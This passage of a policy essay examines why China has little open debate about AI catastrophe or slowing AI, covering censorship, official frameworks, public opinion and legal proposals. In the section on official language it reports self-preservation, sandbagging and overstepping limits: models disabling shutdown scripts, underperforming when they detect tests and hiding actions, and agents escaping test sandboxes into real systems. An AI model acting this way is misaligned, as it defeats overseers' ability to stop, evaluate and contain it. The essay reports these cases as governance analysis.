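These consequences are plausible, but there is no documented case of a Chinese researcher losing a job or a grant for warning about AI catastrophe. Researchers can also reduce the risk by quoting Xi instead of Amodei on human control. This is much harder when they argue for a slowdown, because Xi has not proposed one.

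Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, argues that AI safety must become a domestic priority in China instead of a foreign demand. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he compares AI safety with climate change, which Chinese policymakers came to take seriously after a turning point in the late 2000s. He thinks their concern is genuine because China is trying to use less coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel and cement. Energy security alone would not explain either effort.

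The comparison with climate policy is encouraging, but China could sell solar panels, batteries and electric cars to the rest of the world, and a slowdown in AI offers no similar advantage. Companies might make money from tools for testing and monitoring AI, so the comparison works better for safeguards than for slowing down.

### Evidence of censorship

China censors a great deal, which could explain the lack of open debate, but nobody appears to have documented a case in which censors removed a Chinese article or post for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

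Some prominent coverage is evidence against a general ban. In October 2026 the state-run news outlet The Paper interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, during a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, near Beijing. The headline was "Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?" Miailhe attributed the figure to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and said that industries such as aviation and nuclear power accept only risks far below 1%. He also said that the world had to slow the AI race and that the United States and China would have to agree on how. The website of China Youth Daily, an official newspaper, republished the interview, 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026).

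So a Chinese editor could print both the extinction warning and the call to slow down a month after the foreign ministry had complained of fear-mongering. But Miailhe was safe to quote because he was a foreign guest at the forum, praised China's framework, and asked both countries to slow down together. Quoting a Chinese engineer who told Alibaba to stop training larger models would be a much harder test of what editors can print.

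The clearest omissions elsewhere are in translations of American essays and in the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu's blog post, and they concern politics rather than AI risk. But censors rarely announce what they remove, and nobody can count the articles people decide not to write. Researchers could get better evidence by saving Chinese social media posts about Amodei's essay as they appear and checking later which have disappeared.

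### Control against speed

Channing Lee, who directs global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project, offered a different explanation on 29 September. Lee argued that Americans are debating safety against speed, asking how fast companies should develop frontier models that nobody can fully test or secure, whereas the main tension in China is between control and speed. The Party wants companies and local governments to adopt AI quickly, but it worries that AI will weaken its command over information, data and social order.

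Chen's essay is Lee's best evidence. Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter rules for data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology. He did not propose slowing development. He seems to think that security makes rapid development possible, because the Party can let a technology spread if it is confident of staying in charge.

According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favour control, while the state planning agency and the industry ministry favour speed. The latter two are carrying out a national plan for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials also want to show progress. Lee finds that a smaller group in and around the science ministry, the Shanghai AI Lab and the universities is concerned with frontier risk, but thinks it has much less authority than either of the other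 two groups.

This explains why Amodei's proposal had so little support in the Chinese government. Officials who favour speed would have opposed it. Those who favour control had little reason to back it, because pausing the training of stronger models would not stop existing chatbots from spreading damaging rumours. Lee also found little sign in public military writing that China's armed forces wanted restraint.

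Lee admits that the division is imperfect. It is weakest for the CAC, which censors chatbots but also oversees the committee that wrote the framework's passages on AI escaping human control. The government also doesn't always choose speed. It delayed chatbots in 2023, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China has noted Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases".

The comparison also oversimplifies the American side. Many Americans who oppose a slowdown talk about beating China, and some worry about who would control very powerful AI. But Lee is right that the same event can start different arguments in the two countries. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new result or accident into a story about AGI approaching, whereas China's leaders don't start from the conclusion that it is.

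### Public optimism, off switches and tradition

Some explanations rely on what ordinary Chinese people think, and the best evidence on that concerns their optimism about AI. In a 2024 online survey of adults in 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese samples are more urban, educated and well off than the population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller.

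The question was about products and services, not catastrophe. People can like a translation app and still think AGI could threaten human existence, as respondents did in the survey Brian Tse of Concordia described.

Optimism about AI might keep a Chinese campaign group small, but it can't explain why such groups did not form, because the American nonprofits also started without popular support.

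A second explanation is that Chinese people trust the state to stop a dangerous system. Beijing could "pull the plug" on a rogue AI, impose an internet blackout and arrest those responsible, according to The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Several people gave Labenz a similar account of how the government would shut down a model, which is some evidence that officials think this way. Nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary people share this confidence.

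The confidence is partly reasonable. Su thinks China's central authority over infrastructure and companies may make it better able than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. But that authority does not extend to copies of open-weight models abroad. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment also cautions that neither government appears ready for a loss of control over AI.

The third explanation is cultural, and it has the least evidence. The Straits Times republished the New York Times article with a summary that contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with apocalyptic Western ideas. But the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who drew on Chinese tradition more than most, wanted to build a bomb into every AI. *The Three-Body Problem*, China's most famous science fiction novel, is about a threat to human civilisation. Official Chinese language about AI has also become much more alarming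 since 2024, which is far too fast for an ancient tradition to have changed.

Culture may explain more about the Americans than about the Chinese. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that Western AI developers had been deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when they were young. He called this "sort of a hot take", but it would help explain why a small group took superintelligence seriously before there was much evidence for it.

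Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Many Americans instead expect a sudden leap through recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects slow progress will see less need for a pause. Qian suggests that these expectations reflect the United States' plentiful chips and China's strong robotics industry.

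### How official language changed

The three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework show how official thinking has developed. The first, in September 2024, did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

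The third edition treats part of the problem as something that has already begun. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the introduction describes AI as showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and asks whether its speed and direction could go beyond what people can foresee and control. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script.
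- Some recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done.
- A model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real systems outside.

The last example closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though the box doesn't name any company. Reuters reported in September that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had similarly got around a British testing environment in August.

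The framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority", and it isn't law. On the state television programme *News 1+1*, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick regulators could use to judge companies. Wen thought developers should face stricter safeguards when risk is high and looser ones when it is low. A company could follow this advice without slowing its research.

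Chinese leader Xi Jinping has used similar language. At the World AI Conference in July, he said that AI should "always remain under human control". An AI safety researcher in Shanghai joked to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, sounded much less worried in November 2025, when it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. As AI Safety in China explains, CAICT considered how much harm a risk could do, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. Loss of control scored very high on harm but low on the other two. Leaks of personal data by chatbots ranked higher because they already happen. This method will almost always put risks from future systems near the bottom, since they can't move up until the technology matures. CAICT still recommended watching for loss of control and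 preparing for it.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on AI governance signed Qing Yuan. One passage warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November, so it was unlikely to be an editor's oversight.

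But it takes up only one sentence in a long essay. Qing also attacks unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs, wants to leave companies room to experiment, and doesn't call for a slowdown. Since full agreement is unlikely soon, the essay recommends that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would leave the risk to human survival for later. Some readers also take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

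The Chinese and US governments moved slightly closer in November. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's short account of the meeting gave few further details.

### Control of AI and control of people

When Chinese officials talk about "control," they can mean control of AI or of people, but the context often shows which. The framework's example of a model that disables its own shutdown script is about control of AI, while Chen's warning about fake videos of senior leaders is mostly about control of people. Graylin's contacts near the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information, so officials probably still spend more time on controlling people than on controlling AI.

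The same powers can also serve both purposes. A government that can order every cloud company to shut down a dangerous model can also shut down an app that lets people criticise the government. Rules that require companies to record what their AI agents do would help investigators after an accident, but they would also help the police watch the agents' users.

The two kinds of control conflict when somebody has to report bad news. People can keep AI under control only if engineers, outside testers and journalists can reveal that a model has misbehaved, even when a favoured national company built it. A government that punishes embarrassing disclosures may learn too late that it is losing control of the technology. Officials could protect such reports without allowing much other criticism, but engineers would have to trust officials not to punish them for reporting.

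### Room for debate

Official concern has made it easier to discuss AI catastrophe in China. Writing in a Chinese academic journal in late 2025, Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited scientists' warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival. Zhou argued that China's cabinet should have the legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. This proposal is close to what some American campaigners want.

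At about the same time, experts working under the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international procedures that countries could use in an AI emergency to halt dangerous experiments or withdraw a model. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so there was little sign that political leaders were listening to the experts.

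These proposals would give more power to the state or to governments acting together. Their supporters do not have to accuse the government of failing and can present their work as carrying out its wishes. It would be far riskier to argue that the national plan to spread AI through the economy is reckless, or that China should slow down even if the United States does not. Official concern seems to have made room for the proposals without making these criticisms much safer.

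If Xi, the CAC and *Qiushi* have all warned about loss of control, independent groups may look unnecessary, and an official can reasonably ask what a new nonprofit would add. The best answer is that it could check whether the government and the companies were doing enough, but this is also the answer most likely to worry the official who has to approve the nonprofit.

In the United States, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" in September. The people who held those fears had their own organisations and donors, so they carried on publishing, lobbying and raising money without his agreement. Chinese researchers had more sympathy from their country's leaders that month, but far fewer ways to disagree about what to do next.
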